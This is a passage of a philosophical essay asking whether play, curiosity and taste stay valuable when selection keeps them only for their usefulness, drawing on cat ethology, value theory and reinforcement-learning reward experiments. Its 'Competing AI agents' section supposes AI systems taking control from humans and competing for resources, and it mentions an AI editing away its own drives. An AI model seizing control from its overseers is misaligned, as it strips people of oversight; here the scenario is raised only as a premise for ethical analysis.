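# Whether play, curiosity and taste keep their value when they survive only because they are useful

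## Drives pursued for their own sake and the uses that explain them

People play, look into things that puzzle them and enjoy beauty, mostly for no further reason. Evolutionary biologists look for benefits behind these habits. Play may train the body, curiosity gathers knowledge, and a taste for music may help hold a group together. Both accounts can be true of the same animal at once. A kitten pounces on a dead leaf because the leaf moved and, as far as anyone can tell, because pouncing is fun. It isn't trying to learn to hunt, but kittens may have evolved to pounce because it helps them learn.

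A drive is a standing disposition to pursue some kind of activity, such as playing or finding things out. Its use is the benefit that explains why natural selection keeps it, whether or not the agent knows of that benefit. A kitten that plays has the drive, but if the drive has the use most people assume, the benefit comes months later. The problem is what happens to such drives in a world where only what is useful survives.

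### The kitten's motive and the explanation of it

Researchers recognise play partly by its lack of a practical purpose. *Are These Cats Playing?* (Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues, 2021) sets out five criteria proposed by the ethologist Gordon Burghardt. The behaviour does not fully serve its normal function in the setting where it occurs. It is spontaneous, pleasurable or done for its own sake. It differs in form or timing from the serious version. The animal repeats it, though not rigidly, during some part of its development. The animal starts it when fed, healthy and free from stress. The kitten's play with the leaf meets all five criteria, and none of them includes a later benefit.

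Biologists have a standard way of separating the two accounts. Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate questions, about how a mechanism works, from evolutionary questions, about why organisms have it. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split each of these in two. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, illustrates the scheme with fever. A proximate explanation describes the mechanisms that detect cues and raise body temperature, and how those mechanisms develop in the individual. An evolutionary explanation describes the advantage fever gives and how the mechanisms behind it evolved. For the kitten, the four questions would be what sets off the pounce, how pouncing changes as the kitten grows, how it arose in the kitten's ancestors, and how it affected their survival and reproduction. An answer to one question does not rule out an answer to another, so "for fun" and "because it trains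 hunters" can both be true.

Mayr's favourite example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch and flew south on the night of 25 August. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, Mayr argued that the bird flew because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced successfully. This explanation does not require the warbler to aim at reproducing or, in Mayr's view, to have any goal at all. A kitten probably does have motives, which makes it easier to confuse what the animal wants with what the wanting is good for.

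The obvious explanation for a drive may also be wrong, as with the idea that cats play to practise hunting. In a doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, Caro found that domestic cats that had met a kind of prey as kittens caught it better as adults, with little carry-over to other kinds. Having their mother present during those early encounters also helped, but object play had no effect on predatory behaviour. Fear Free Pets' *What Current Science Tells Us About Cat Play*, which draws on the cat researcher Mikel Delgado, likewise finds little support in the research for play as hunting practice.

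Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues mention that play may train the mind and social skills as well as movement. They also report a view that a cat toying with a rat is hunting rather than playing. On this view, the cat is torn between the urge to attack and the fear of injury, and its exaggerated movements keep it clear of the rat's teeth. The effect of hunger fits this view fairly well, since hungry cats will take on larger toys that they otherwise ignore. This uncertainty does not undermine the distinction between motive and use, because one can be wrong about the use of pouncing and still be right that the kitten's motive is something else. But predicting that selection will protect a drive for its use requires knowing what the use is, which is hard to establish even for kittens.

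### Ends and means

Philosophers make a related distinction between final and instrumental value. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. Many writers say "intrinsic" or "terminal" instead of "final", and *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Zimmerman and Bradley, 2025) includes "in itself" and "in its own right" among the other phrases for "for its own sake".

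Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a person who wants chocolate in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. To get it, they want to drive to the shop, so they want to get into the car, so they pocket the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop, they no longer have a reason to drive there or take the keys.

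The example also lets us test the motive by removing the supposed end and seeing whether the activity stops. A well-fed indoor cat that will never need to catch a mouse still pounces. Someone absorbed in a puzzle keeps working on it after learning that curiosity spread because it helped their ancestors find food, even if their fridge is full. In both cases the use explains how the drive arose but is not one of the agent's own ends. Such drives are non-instrumental, meaning that the agent pursues their object for its own sake.

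That claim is about psychology and does not establish what is valuable. An agent could pursue something worthless for its own sake, such as the largest possible pile of titanium cubes. Humans often pursue things of final value for their own sake, which makes it easy to confuse the drive with the value.

### Godshatter

Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, including through relatives who share them. In humans, selection by that criterion produced many separate desires, none of which is a desire for fitness. Yudkowsky calls these desires "godshatter" in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*.

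In his account, for most of the history of animal life no brain could represent fitness, let alone plan for it; humans formed the explicit concept only in the twentieth century. But selection could favour brains that generate a reward for events which, in the ancestral environment, tended to precede reproduction. The reward had to come soon after the behaviour, even when the reproductive benefit was distant. For example, the sugar in an apple eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps the animal alive through winter, and the animal mates in spring. The animal understands none of this, but the apple tastes good, and its brain only has to work out how to get more apples off the tree.

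When some primates later became able to reason about consequences across many domains, they used that ability to plan how to get the rewards they already had, such as food, sex and allies. Adding a planner to the old rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one explicit aim. So behaviours that selection had kept because they led to offspring became ends in themselves for the creatures that carried them out. These ends persisted when circumstances changed. People still enjoy sex with contraception, chocolate beyond any nutritional need, and recordings of Bach.

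Curiosity has the same structure on this account. Human curiosity responds to certain features of a problem and ignores others. Yudkowsky interprets this selectivity as a genetic record that ancestors who inquired in this way left more descendants. A curious person feels the urge to inquire but has no access to that record.

Yudkowsky concedes that a creature that wanted only descendants is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures do not reproduce, and it would investigate oddities with no obvious use because it knew that such inquiries had proved useful before. Evolution could not rewrite brains fast enough to produce such a creature, but he allows that another billion years of selection might. If so, humans love play and learning because evolution is slow, and a faster process might remove that love.

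The essay argues from general facts about selection and brains and reports no experiments. It explains convincingly how a drive can operate even when it doesn't serve the use that explains it. It gives much less support for any particular account of what a given drive was for, and Caro's findings on kittens show how easily a plausible account can be wrong.

### Three senses of curiosity

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the same institute, turned this separation against a common way of reasoning about AI. People often tell him that a capable AI is bound to be curious "just like us", since a mind without curiosity could not learn. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* he replies that the word covers three different things:

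1. a pleasure, something people care about for its own sake;
2. an evolved drive, by which evolution got certain adaptive behaviours into humans;
3. a set of behaviours that help a mind figure out the world, such as noticing surprises and staying with them until an explanation turns up.

To achieve difficult things in an unfamiliar world, any mind probably needs the behaviours associated with curiosity. But it might have them without enjoying them or valuing inquiry for its own sake. The argument for curious AI assumes that the human way of producing these behaviours is the only one.

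Soares makes the same point about survival. A robot cannot fetch the coffee if a truck has flattened it, so it needs to avoid trucks (he borrows the coffee example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell). It could do so without any fear of death, by working out that being hit would leave the coffee unfetched and rejecting any plan that ends under a truck. One reader of the post contrasted this with his own aversion to death, which is not weakened by learning why evolution gave it to him. He would not be content to die just because he had a million offspring, though he could be persuaded to die for goals he held dear.

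The argument for curious AI needs two steps, and each can fail separately. One step infers a drive from useful behaviour. But people often gather information without being curious about it, as when someone reads a dull manual because they need to fix the boiler. A mind that could estimate the value of each piece of information might do all its learning that way.

The other step leads from a drive to a pleasure worth having. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human curiosity involves much more than an impulse to investigate. In humans, the impulse is connected to a general sense of desire for an answer, and getting the answer is connected to a general sense of satisfaction. People also regard understanding as a good thing to want, and they feel a little kinship with a raccoon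 fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish. On their account, each of these is additional machinery, so a mind could have the impulse without the rest.

In the best reply under Soares's post, a commenter grants that a superintelligence could plan its way into curious behaviour, but argues that something has to make it that capable first, and that a curiosity drive is a very effective supplement to other rewards while a system is still learning. The commenter therefore expects powerful AIs to have such drives unless their makers work to prevent it. This seems to me too strong as a claim about every training method, but the argument does make it a good deal more likely that a mind that has to learn will have the drive as well as the behaviour.

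Evidence that a drive is pursued for its own sake does little to settle whether it brings a pleasure worth having. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. Soares only suspects that AIs will not care about curiosity for its own sake, and he and Yudkowsky accept that language models may end up with some useful strategies among their final goals, as humans did.

### Four fates of a drive

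If a drive and its use can come apart, selection on the use may leave the drive in any of four conditions.

- Kept whole: guppies in Trinidad that researchers moved to a habitat with few predators still schooled as before 16 years later.
- Trimmed, so that parts without benefit go and the rest remains: desert bighorn sheep that have probably lived without ticks for centuries still groom against them, but at a low rate for hoofed animals.
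- Replaced by another process that does the same work: a robot cat could receive a copy of a trained hunter's brain and never need to play, as the essayist Gwern suggests in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*.
- Lost, with nothing in its place: domestic cats have a defective gene for the sweet receptor and are indifferent to sugar, as Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, report.

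Cats lack the pleasure in sweetness that leads a human to climb the tree in Yudkowsky's apple example. *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* traces 11 separate losses of the sweet receptor among the carnivores and their relatives.

The guppy and sheep examples come from *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022), a review of behaviours that outlast their benefits. Nobody knows whether a guppy schools for its own sake, so these cases show how selection affects dispositions in general. Under relaxed selection, a behaviour that no longer helps but does little harm can persist for a very long time. Some populations of California ground squirrels have lived without dangerous snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years, and they still approach snake-like sticks with caution. Under reversed selection, the behaviour has become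 harmful and is more likely to be reduced or lost.

Even then, selection may remove something other than the drive. Male field crickets in Hawaii attract parasites when they sing. Many have lost the wing structures that produce the sound but still make the singing movements. Rayner and colleagues think that behaviour often outlasts the associated body parts, partly because a behaviour performed only in certain situations puts an animal at a disadvantage only in those situations. They add that nobody has yet tested the pattern quantitatively.

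Drives can survive for a long time without being useful, at least in animals. This may not apply as well to other kinds of agent. A squirrel cannot inspect its fear of snakes and delete it, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with something more efficient if it could.

### Competing AI agents

The four fates matter most if AI systems take control from humans and compete with one another for resources. The agents that survive and copy themselves best would come to make up most of the population. They would presumably still have to explore, practise and convince each other of their qualities, which some people find reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a common argument for building superintelligence quickly, according to which AIs would value novelty because they must learn, and beauty because mathematicians use a sense of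 beauty to make discoveries and music helps people coordinate.

Soares's distinction means there is no guarantee that the agents' exploring, practising and signalling would be worth having, even if they did all of it better than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry two decades earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He points out that the dispositions behind humour, games, art and scientific discovery were adaptive in the human past, and asks why we should be confident that they will remain so when the fittest life might be one of unbroken drudgery. He also imagines a rich and complex society that contains no one whose welfare matters. He predicts neither outcome, but uses them to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things worth valuing.

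Replacing a drive or losing it outright is a clear danger, but trimming one is harder to judge. An agent with trimmed curiosity might still investigate every unexplained signal but no longer delight in idle puzzles. Whether that is a small loss or most of what mattered depends on what made curiosity valuable. A drive might also survive whole, enjoyment included, but only because the enjoyment is useful. This may always have been true of human play and curiosity, and biology cannot settle whether such a drive has lost anything.

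## What would make a surviving drive hollow

A drive is hollow if it still does its work but has lost what made it valuable. Suppose that competition leaves only the drives that pay. A short argument would make all of them hollow:

1. The drive persists only because it is useful.
2. Anything that persists only because it is useful has only instrumental value.
3. So the surviving drive has no final value.

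In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan quotes a 1958 passage in which Hannah Arendt raised a similar worry about people who judge everything by what it is for. She thought that making usefulness itself the point leads to meaninglessness. Arendt was describing people who had lost sight of anything worth doing for its own sake. The numbered argument is broader, because it would apply even to a creature that plays purely for fun, if the fun survives only because it is useful.

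### Causes and grounds

Step 2 is false as it stands. Suppose a town keeps an old oak only because its roots hold up the riverbank, and the council would fell it if the roots rotted. The oak is also beautiful, and learning why the council keeps it does not make it any less so. If beauty has final value, the oak's beauty is a reason to be glad the tree is still there, even though it survives only because it is useful.

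The cause of an attitude can differ from its content. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss an admirer who treasures a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, partly out of a wish for some connection with her. They accept that this wish may help explain the admirer's attitude, but deny that it makes the attitude instrumental, since the admirer does not just find the dress handy for some purpose. Likewise, someone's absorption in a puzzle is not instrumental just because selection preserved their curiosity for its usefulness.

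In step 1, a drive is useful if it raises an agent's fitness, meaning the agent's expected success at surviving, copying itself or gaining resources compared with its rivals. But being useful in this sense does not guarantee instrumental value, which, as Zimmerman and Bradley explain, derives from the goodness of what a thing leads to. The spikes on a flu virus raise the virus's fitness, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them valuable in any way. So a drive that helps an agent multiply gets no instrumental value from doing so unless more copies of the agent would be good or would lead to something good.

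### Ends on condition of usefulness

Someone might defend a weaker version of step 2 by arguing that a drive's value must be instrumental if that value would vanish along with the drive's usefulness. The oak's beauty has nothing to do with its roots, whereas the satisfaction of finding something out may be part of how curiosity works.

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, gives a reason to reject this inference. She argues that "intrinsic" and "instrumental", which philosophers often treat as opposites, belong to two separate distinctions. The first is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. The second is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. So people could value a thing as an end even if its value came from outside it.

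Her best-known example is a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if humans did not feel the cold. But people who want a mink coat will not swap it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better, and they might list it with adventure and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. She also mentions enamelled frying pans and handsome china, which people may choose partly for their own sakes, but only on condition that they are useful. An agent could love play in the same way, even if it would not love play that had no use.

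A good can depend on a condition without serving it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, notes that Kant thought happiness good only when a good will accompanies it. On her reading, his main reason was that a good will makes a person deserve happiness, not that happiness helps anyone to be good. Langton accepts Korsgaard's separation but finds the scheme too narrow, because the way people value a thing can differ from the value it has. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it as an instrument. A miser values money for its own sake, although its value is only instrumental, and a philistine values a Picasso only because it impresses his friends, although the painting is worth more than that. So neither an agent's devotion to its curiosity nor its use of curiosity as a tool would prove whether curiosity has final value.

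Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, goes further than Korsgaard and argues that usefulness can be part of what gives a thing final value. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen will never again serve so great a good, but Kagan thinks we could reasonably value its continued existence for its own sake because of what it did. If he is right, a drive's usefulness might even add to its final value, and curiosity might be worth more for having led people to medicine.

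In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker objects that value of this kind depends on the value of something else, and argues that every main account of final value rules this out. If the pen has final value, it has it because of its instrumental value, which it has because the result of the signing was good. The same reasoning applies to the mink coat and to the dress, which nobody would treasure if Diana had been a villain. Tucker thinks these things have sentimental value instead.

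The objection looks strong against the pen, because it is hard to say what is good about that pen apart from the good it did. But it gives little support to the hollowness argument. A defender of surviving drives can hold that play is good because of the delight in it, and that its usefulness only explains why it has survived. The value of play would then come from delight rather than fitness, even if the delight would die out once it stopped raising fitness.

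### Keeping an end because it is good to have

A kitten doesn't know what its play is for, but an agent that could inspect and edit its own motives might know exactly how useful its curiosity is and keep it for that reason. Such an agent would seem to have turned its curiosity into a means to an end.

People can have practical reasons for wanting ends that are not themselves practical. Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, starts from the familiar view that usefulness belongs to means, which get their value from an end outside them. He then considers how useful it is to have final ends at all. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, credits him with suggesting that a desire to avoid boredom could be enough to make people look for things to live for. Frankfurt also imagines someone who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. He thinks a life devoted to pressing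 it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a lesser end that required complex and varied activity.

Schmidtz develops this into an account of how people come to have final ends. In his example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on surgery, and in time she practises it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end. He argues that her reason for choosing surgery as an end need not be her reason for pursuing it, so she need not be pursuing it as a means to having a career. Similarly, he could have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, and still want to write after he retired.

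Schmidtz also considers what happens when the original aim disappears. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to operate. But her aim was to settle on a career, and although that aim ends once she has settled on one, her devotion to surgery remains. Schmidtz compares aims like this to launching pads, which serve their purpose by being left behind. He grants that how often people's reasons change this way is an empirical question.

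Under continuing competition, though, the original reason for the drive still matters, because the drive must remain useful to survive. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a closer parallel, a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a coach's advice, he devotes himself to the game itself. He plays better and finds that he now plays more for the sake of playing. He still wants to win, and he would have dropped the new attitude if his results had not improved, but on the court he no longer thinks about results all the time.

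Railton uses the same structure to defend people who love someone and also believe they should do whatever is best overall. He contrasts two husbands, John and Juan. John takes care of Anne because he thinks people should help where they are especially well placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt, since his reason is hardly about her. Juan takes care of Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. He would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible, but he does not look after Linda in order to improve the world.

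Railton distinguishes the strength of a commitment from its structure. On his view, a commitment that someone would give up in certain circumstances can still be a commitment to an end as such. Otherwise nobody could be committed in this way to both a spouse and a child, because one commitment would have to give way if the two conflicted.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) reply that Railton has misplaced the problem, because the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. A friend who would end the friendship whenever it failed to serve the general good may be a poor friend, however warm his everyday motives are. One could similarly object that if an agent monitors its own curiosity and is ready to delete it, that readiness already affects how the agent cares about finding things out.

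The charge is probably more serious the more often the agent checks whether the drive is useful, and the less it takes for the drive to fail. Someone who reconsiders a friendship after five miserable years differs greatly from someone who recalculates after every phone call. Railton concedes that "genuine affection" would be a strained description of a bond that the least change could break. Intense competition might push agents towards constant recalculation, and his defence would then apply to them less well. The charge has much less force when selection, rather than the agent, removes drives that stop being useful. If play stopped being useful, playful cats would leave fewer kittens, but no kitten stands ready to give up play for that reason.

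### The symmetry reply and the rejoinder

One reply to the hollowness argument needs no theory of value. On the usual evolutionary accounts, human play and curiosity also survived because they were useful. If surviving for that reason left a drive with only instrumental value, human play would have been hollow all along. So anyone who thinks a child's game has some worth of its own has to reject step 2. Someone could instead accept that human play is hollow too, but then competition among AI agents could not make it any hollower, and the original worry disappears.

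The symmetry reply shows that usefulness alone cannot make a drive hollow. It does not show that the drives of competing AI agents would be worth having, because those drives might lack something that human ones have. The most likely candidate is a tendency to operate even when the drive isn't useful. People spend evenings on crosswords and memorise the names of dinosaurs, and it's hard to believe that this is useful every time.

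Railton's discussion of emergencies helps explain why a drive that only loosely fits its use can last. Someone disposed to help at once will sometimes make mistakes that a moment's thought would have prevented. That disposition may still be the best one to have, since nobody can train themselves to act quickly in exactly the cases where speed is best, and each refinement has drawbacks.

Suppose an agent comes across 100 puzzles, of which 20 bring a net gain of 10 units each and the other 80 waste 1 unit each. An agent that is curious about all of them ends up with 200 − 80 = 120 units. An agent that works only on the useful 20 gets 200 units, minus whatever it uses to tell the puzzles apart. If sorting takes 90 units, the second agent ends up with 110, less than the first, so selection keeps the idle curiosity along with the useful kind. If sorting takes 5 units, the second agent ends up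 with 195, and selection favors trimming the idle curiosity. In general, trimming is an advantage when sorting uses less than the waste it prevents.

The rejoinder to the symmetry reply is that humans kept the 80 useless puzzles because getting rid of them was too hard. Agents with better foresight, or with the ability to adjust their own motives, would presumably find it easier to sort useful puzzles from useless ones, and stronger selection on these agents could remove all 80.

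The rejoinder is a better argument than the original because it does not infer that something lacks value from the fact that it is useful. But it also has to assume that much of the value lay in the parts that selection would remove. Suppose selection leaves an agent that delights in 20 puzzles instead of 100. If what matters is the delight of solving a puzzle, the agent has less of a good thing, but what it has is not hollow. It may have lost nearly everything that matters, however, if the value lay in being interested in things whether or not they are useful.

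### Four tests

The rival accounts of value suggest four questions to ask about a surviving drive:

1. Does the agent experience anything when it plays or finds something out?
2. Does it pursue the object of the drive for its own sake?
3. Does the drive still reach objects that bring no benefit?
4. Does the drive connect with other things the agent cares about?

The test of experience comes from hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad. Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill all held versions of it. For a hedonist, an agent that explores without feeling anything gets nothing of final value from exploring, and the same would be true of every agent in the society Bostrom imagined, which has no conscious beings. G. E. Moore thought hedonism absurd because it implies that a world containing nothing but pleasure would be better than one with slightly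 less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences its user wants, raises a similar difficulty, and Railton observes that most people rebel at the idea of it.

These objections count against the claim that good experiences are all that matters, but not against the more modest claim that nothing is valuable without experience, which is all the test requires. Kagan (2009), for instance, rejects hedonism as a theory of well-being but still holds that people are well off only if they take pleasure in goods that are objectively worth having. Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, argues that everything good must be good for someone. Her view leaves open whether that someone must be conscious, but it rules out value in the activity of a mechanism for which nothing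 can go well or badly. Opponents of the modest claim can point to a wilderness untouched by humans, which some environmental philosophers value for its own sake. If they are right, unfelt exploration might have value too, though it is far from obvious what the two have in common.

Pursuing something for its own sake matters most to those who trace value to desire or choice. Korsgaard's *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* groups hedonism and desire theories as "subjectivism" because both identify good ends by reference to a psychological state. A desire theorist could say that finding things out is good for an agent that wants it as an end. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, an end such as happiness gets its value because a person of good will chooses it.

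Moore held that a thing's intrinsic goodness does not depend on whether anyone cares about it. Langton also disagrees with Korsgaard about how value arises, and one of her examples is a child who values a tattered, worthless teddy bear for its own sake. An agent devoted to piling up titanium cubes would also pass the test of valuing something for its own sake. To these critics, passing the test shows something about the agent's character, but not that what it pursues is good.

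The third test, about objects that bring no benefit, fits best with the view that some things are good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. William Frankena's list of such goods, which Zimmerman and Bradley reproduce, includes knowledge, aesthetic experience, achievement, adventure and novelty. If these things are good in themselves, it matters how many of them a drive can lead us to. People whose curiosity was limited to what is useful would ignore the many truths that bring no benefit.

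The letters that a young woman named Maria von Herbert wrote to Kant in the 1790s, which Langton recounts, suggest how this might look in a human life. Von Herbert had given up studying the sciences and the arts because she thought she lacked the talent to advance them and saw no need to know them for her own sake. She met the demands of morality easily and found her life empty. Langton calls the letter a study of depression, so her loss of interest may have been a symptom of her misery more than its cause.

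Hedonists will answer that truths nobody enjoys are not worth learning. Even someone who accepts Frankena's list can doubt the test, because useful truths are still truths. An agent that wants to understand only its power supply and its rivals still gains knowledge. On this theory, its curiosity gives it access to less of what is good, which is a real loss but doesn't make the curiosity hollow.

The test of connection fits with accounts that look for value in a whole life. Frankfurt holds, in a passage Schmidtz quotes, that a person cannot ask how to live without already caring about some things. Schmidtz judges an end by how much it gives someone to live for, including how it affects their ability to care about anything else. He worries about a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to find other things important. Human curiosity would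 pass the test easily, given the links to other feelings that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Against this, Moore proposed to find out what is good by imagining each thing existing in complete isolation, and anything good under those conditions needs no connections. A hedonist would say the same of a single moment of delight. Schmidtz cautions against judging single-minded people too quickly and mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no family, job or home and published around 1,500 papers. The kind of connection also matters. A drive kept only as far as it is useful is already closely connected to the agent's other aims, because it serves them. The test of connection requires something more, such as a discovery that changes what the agent hopes for.

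### Two agents at a puzzle

Suppose two agents are each looking for the rule behind a long sequence of numbers, and each believes the rule will unlock a store of energy. They try the same guesses in the same order, so no observer can tell them apart. Then both learn that the store is empty. One, the quitter, stops at once, while the other, the stayer, continues until it finds the rule.

The news removes the benefit but leaves the puzzle unchanged. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, recommends this kind of isolation for telling means from ends. The stayer is still curious about the puzzle when it brings no benefit, so the curiosity passes the third test on this occasion. It probably passes the second as well, since the obvious ulterior motive is gone.

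The agents' behavior may not reveal their motives. The stayer may expect the practice to help with the next puzzle, or it may just be slow to change course. The quitter may love number sequences but have been so short of energy that it had to search elsewhere. Experiments on rewarding people for what they enjoy also raise the possibility that past rewards changed the quitter's motives. A better test would give both agents plenty of energy, free time and a puzzle that could teach them nothing useful. If the quitter still left the puzzle alone, it had probably wanted only the energy.

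This behaviour doesn't show whether either agent experiences anything. The quitter might have enjoyed every partial solution until it stopped, and the stayer might have felt nothing throughout, in which case a hedonist would find more value in the quitter's work. The test of connection requires different evidence, such as whether the stayer later notices the same rule in a piece of music and cares about having noticed it.

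A third agent makes the dispute harder. Selection has narrowed its curiosity so that it takes an interest in a sequence only when there is some prospect of benefit. While interested, it is wholly absorbed in the sequence and never thinks about energy. When it learns that the sequence will bring no benefit, the interest stops and the agent does not miss it. A hedonist might find nothing wrong with the hours of absorption. Railton could point out that the tennis player would also have given up his devotion to the game if it had not helped him, while critics who side with Cocking and Oakley could reply that this dependence on benefit is part of what the interest is. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake would regret all the sequences the agent will never look at.

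Calling this third agent's curiosity entirely hollow seems too strong, at least if being absorbed in a puzzle feels like something to it. But it has clearly lost something that the stayer still has. By the earlier arithmetic, competition would favour the stayer over the trimmed agent only where sorting useful puzzles from useless ones uses more resources than working on the useless ones wastes. It would favour the quitter over both if wanting the answer for its own sake did nothing to help an agent find it.

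## Why selection builds agents that want more than success

An interest in the answer often helps an agent find it, and when it does, competition does not favour the quitter. In computer experiments, agents that learned only from food rewards ended up with less food than agents that were also rewarded for opening boxes or for trying things they had not tried lately.

The experiments use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The rule that assigns rewards is called the reward function, and designers usually choose one that measures success at the task. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, computer scientists and psychologists at the universities of Michigan and Massachusetts, studied whether a different reward function could make the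 program more successful at the task.

### The best reward for a learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the fitness that decides whether its kind spreads. Most work on learning agents treats the two as one. They then defined the optimal reward function, R*, as the one that leads to the fittest lives on average:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

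- R is a candidate reward function, taken from all those that the agent's design allows.
- h is the life history of an agent that learns from R. It contains everything the agent observes and does in a world drawn at random from those its kind might be born into.
- F(h) is the fitness of that life, such as the number of meals eaten.
- E[F(h)] is the expected fitness, which averages over the possible worlds and over chance events within each.
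- "argmax over R" picks out the R for which this average is highest.

The search for R* stands in for natural selection, or for an engineer trying out designs, and takes place outside the agent's life. During its life, the agent learns from R alone and must discover for itself whatever differs from one world to the next. The best reward function should therefore reflect what the worlds have in common, such as the fact that food comes in boxes, and leave the agent to learn where the boxes are.

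One of the candidates rewards fitness alone, by rewarding each meal and nothing else. R* is the best of the candidates, so it can never do worse than this one. Whenever another candidate does better than it does, selection favours agents that pursue something besides success.

### Water, boxes and worms

In an experiment from the 2009 paper, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to its fitness, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some reward functions made drinking too attractive, so their agents spent far more time free of thirst but were less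 fit.

Thirst is a bodily need with an obvious use. Another experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, comes closer to play. Walls divide the same kind of grid into four rooms, and boxes sit in two of the four corners, which makes six possible worlds. When the agent opens a closed box, the box stands half open for one step. The agent must eat on the next step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and once closed it contains food again. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and satisfies its hunger for one step.

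The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location. They tested two conditions and averaged the results over 200 sampled worlds. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life, so the agent could not gain any fitness before step 10,000, whatever its reward function.

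The best reward function in the step condition still favoured opening boxes. A hungry agent received −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, whereas the best fitness-based reward gave −0.01 at every hungry step, whatever the state of the boxes. Since a learner responds to differences between rewards, the smaller penalty was enough to make it open boxes. It spent the first half of its life running between empty boxes, and by the time food appeared it had already learned to go to the boxes and open them. At step 9,999 this activity had brought no benefit, and an observer would have found it as hard to explain as people find the kitten and the leaf.

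The difference lasted after the food arrived. The agent with the fitness-based reward tended to wait beside one box for it to close, while an agent with the best reward kept running between the two. Running was more efficient because a box took ten steps to close on average and the trip usually took fewer. But selection would not favour the strongest possible attraction to boxes, because agents that learned from some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time and did not stop to eat.

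In a third world, a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches it, and it does not remember which corridors it has just checked. It plans with a model of the world learned from experience, which wrongly leads it to expect worms where it has eaten them before. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5, and one with the best reward function the researchers found ate 408.7.

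That reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to novelty. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. It is 0 for an action the bird has just taken there and approaches 1 the longer the bird goes without repeating it. The bird therefore got most of its worms by following a reward unrelated to eating. The term also rewards novelty whether or not it is useful, so the bird would be rewarded for walking into a wall if it had not done so recently. In that respect the bird resembles the agent that takes an interest in all 100 puzzles because sorting them takes too much effort.

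Singh and colleagues use these results to explain animal behavior that an older theory could not. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation came from bodily needs, or from things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. But hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned to associate exploring with food. The appeal of exploring also lasts without further pairing with food, whereas a learned association would fade. This is good evidence that the drive is inborn. The experiments add a reason why selection might build it in, even though each animal could in principle learn that exploring leads to food.

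### What happens when agents can plan further

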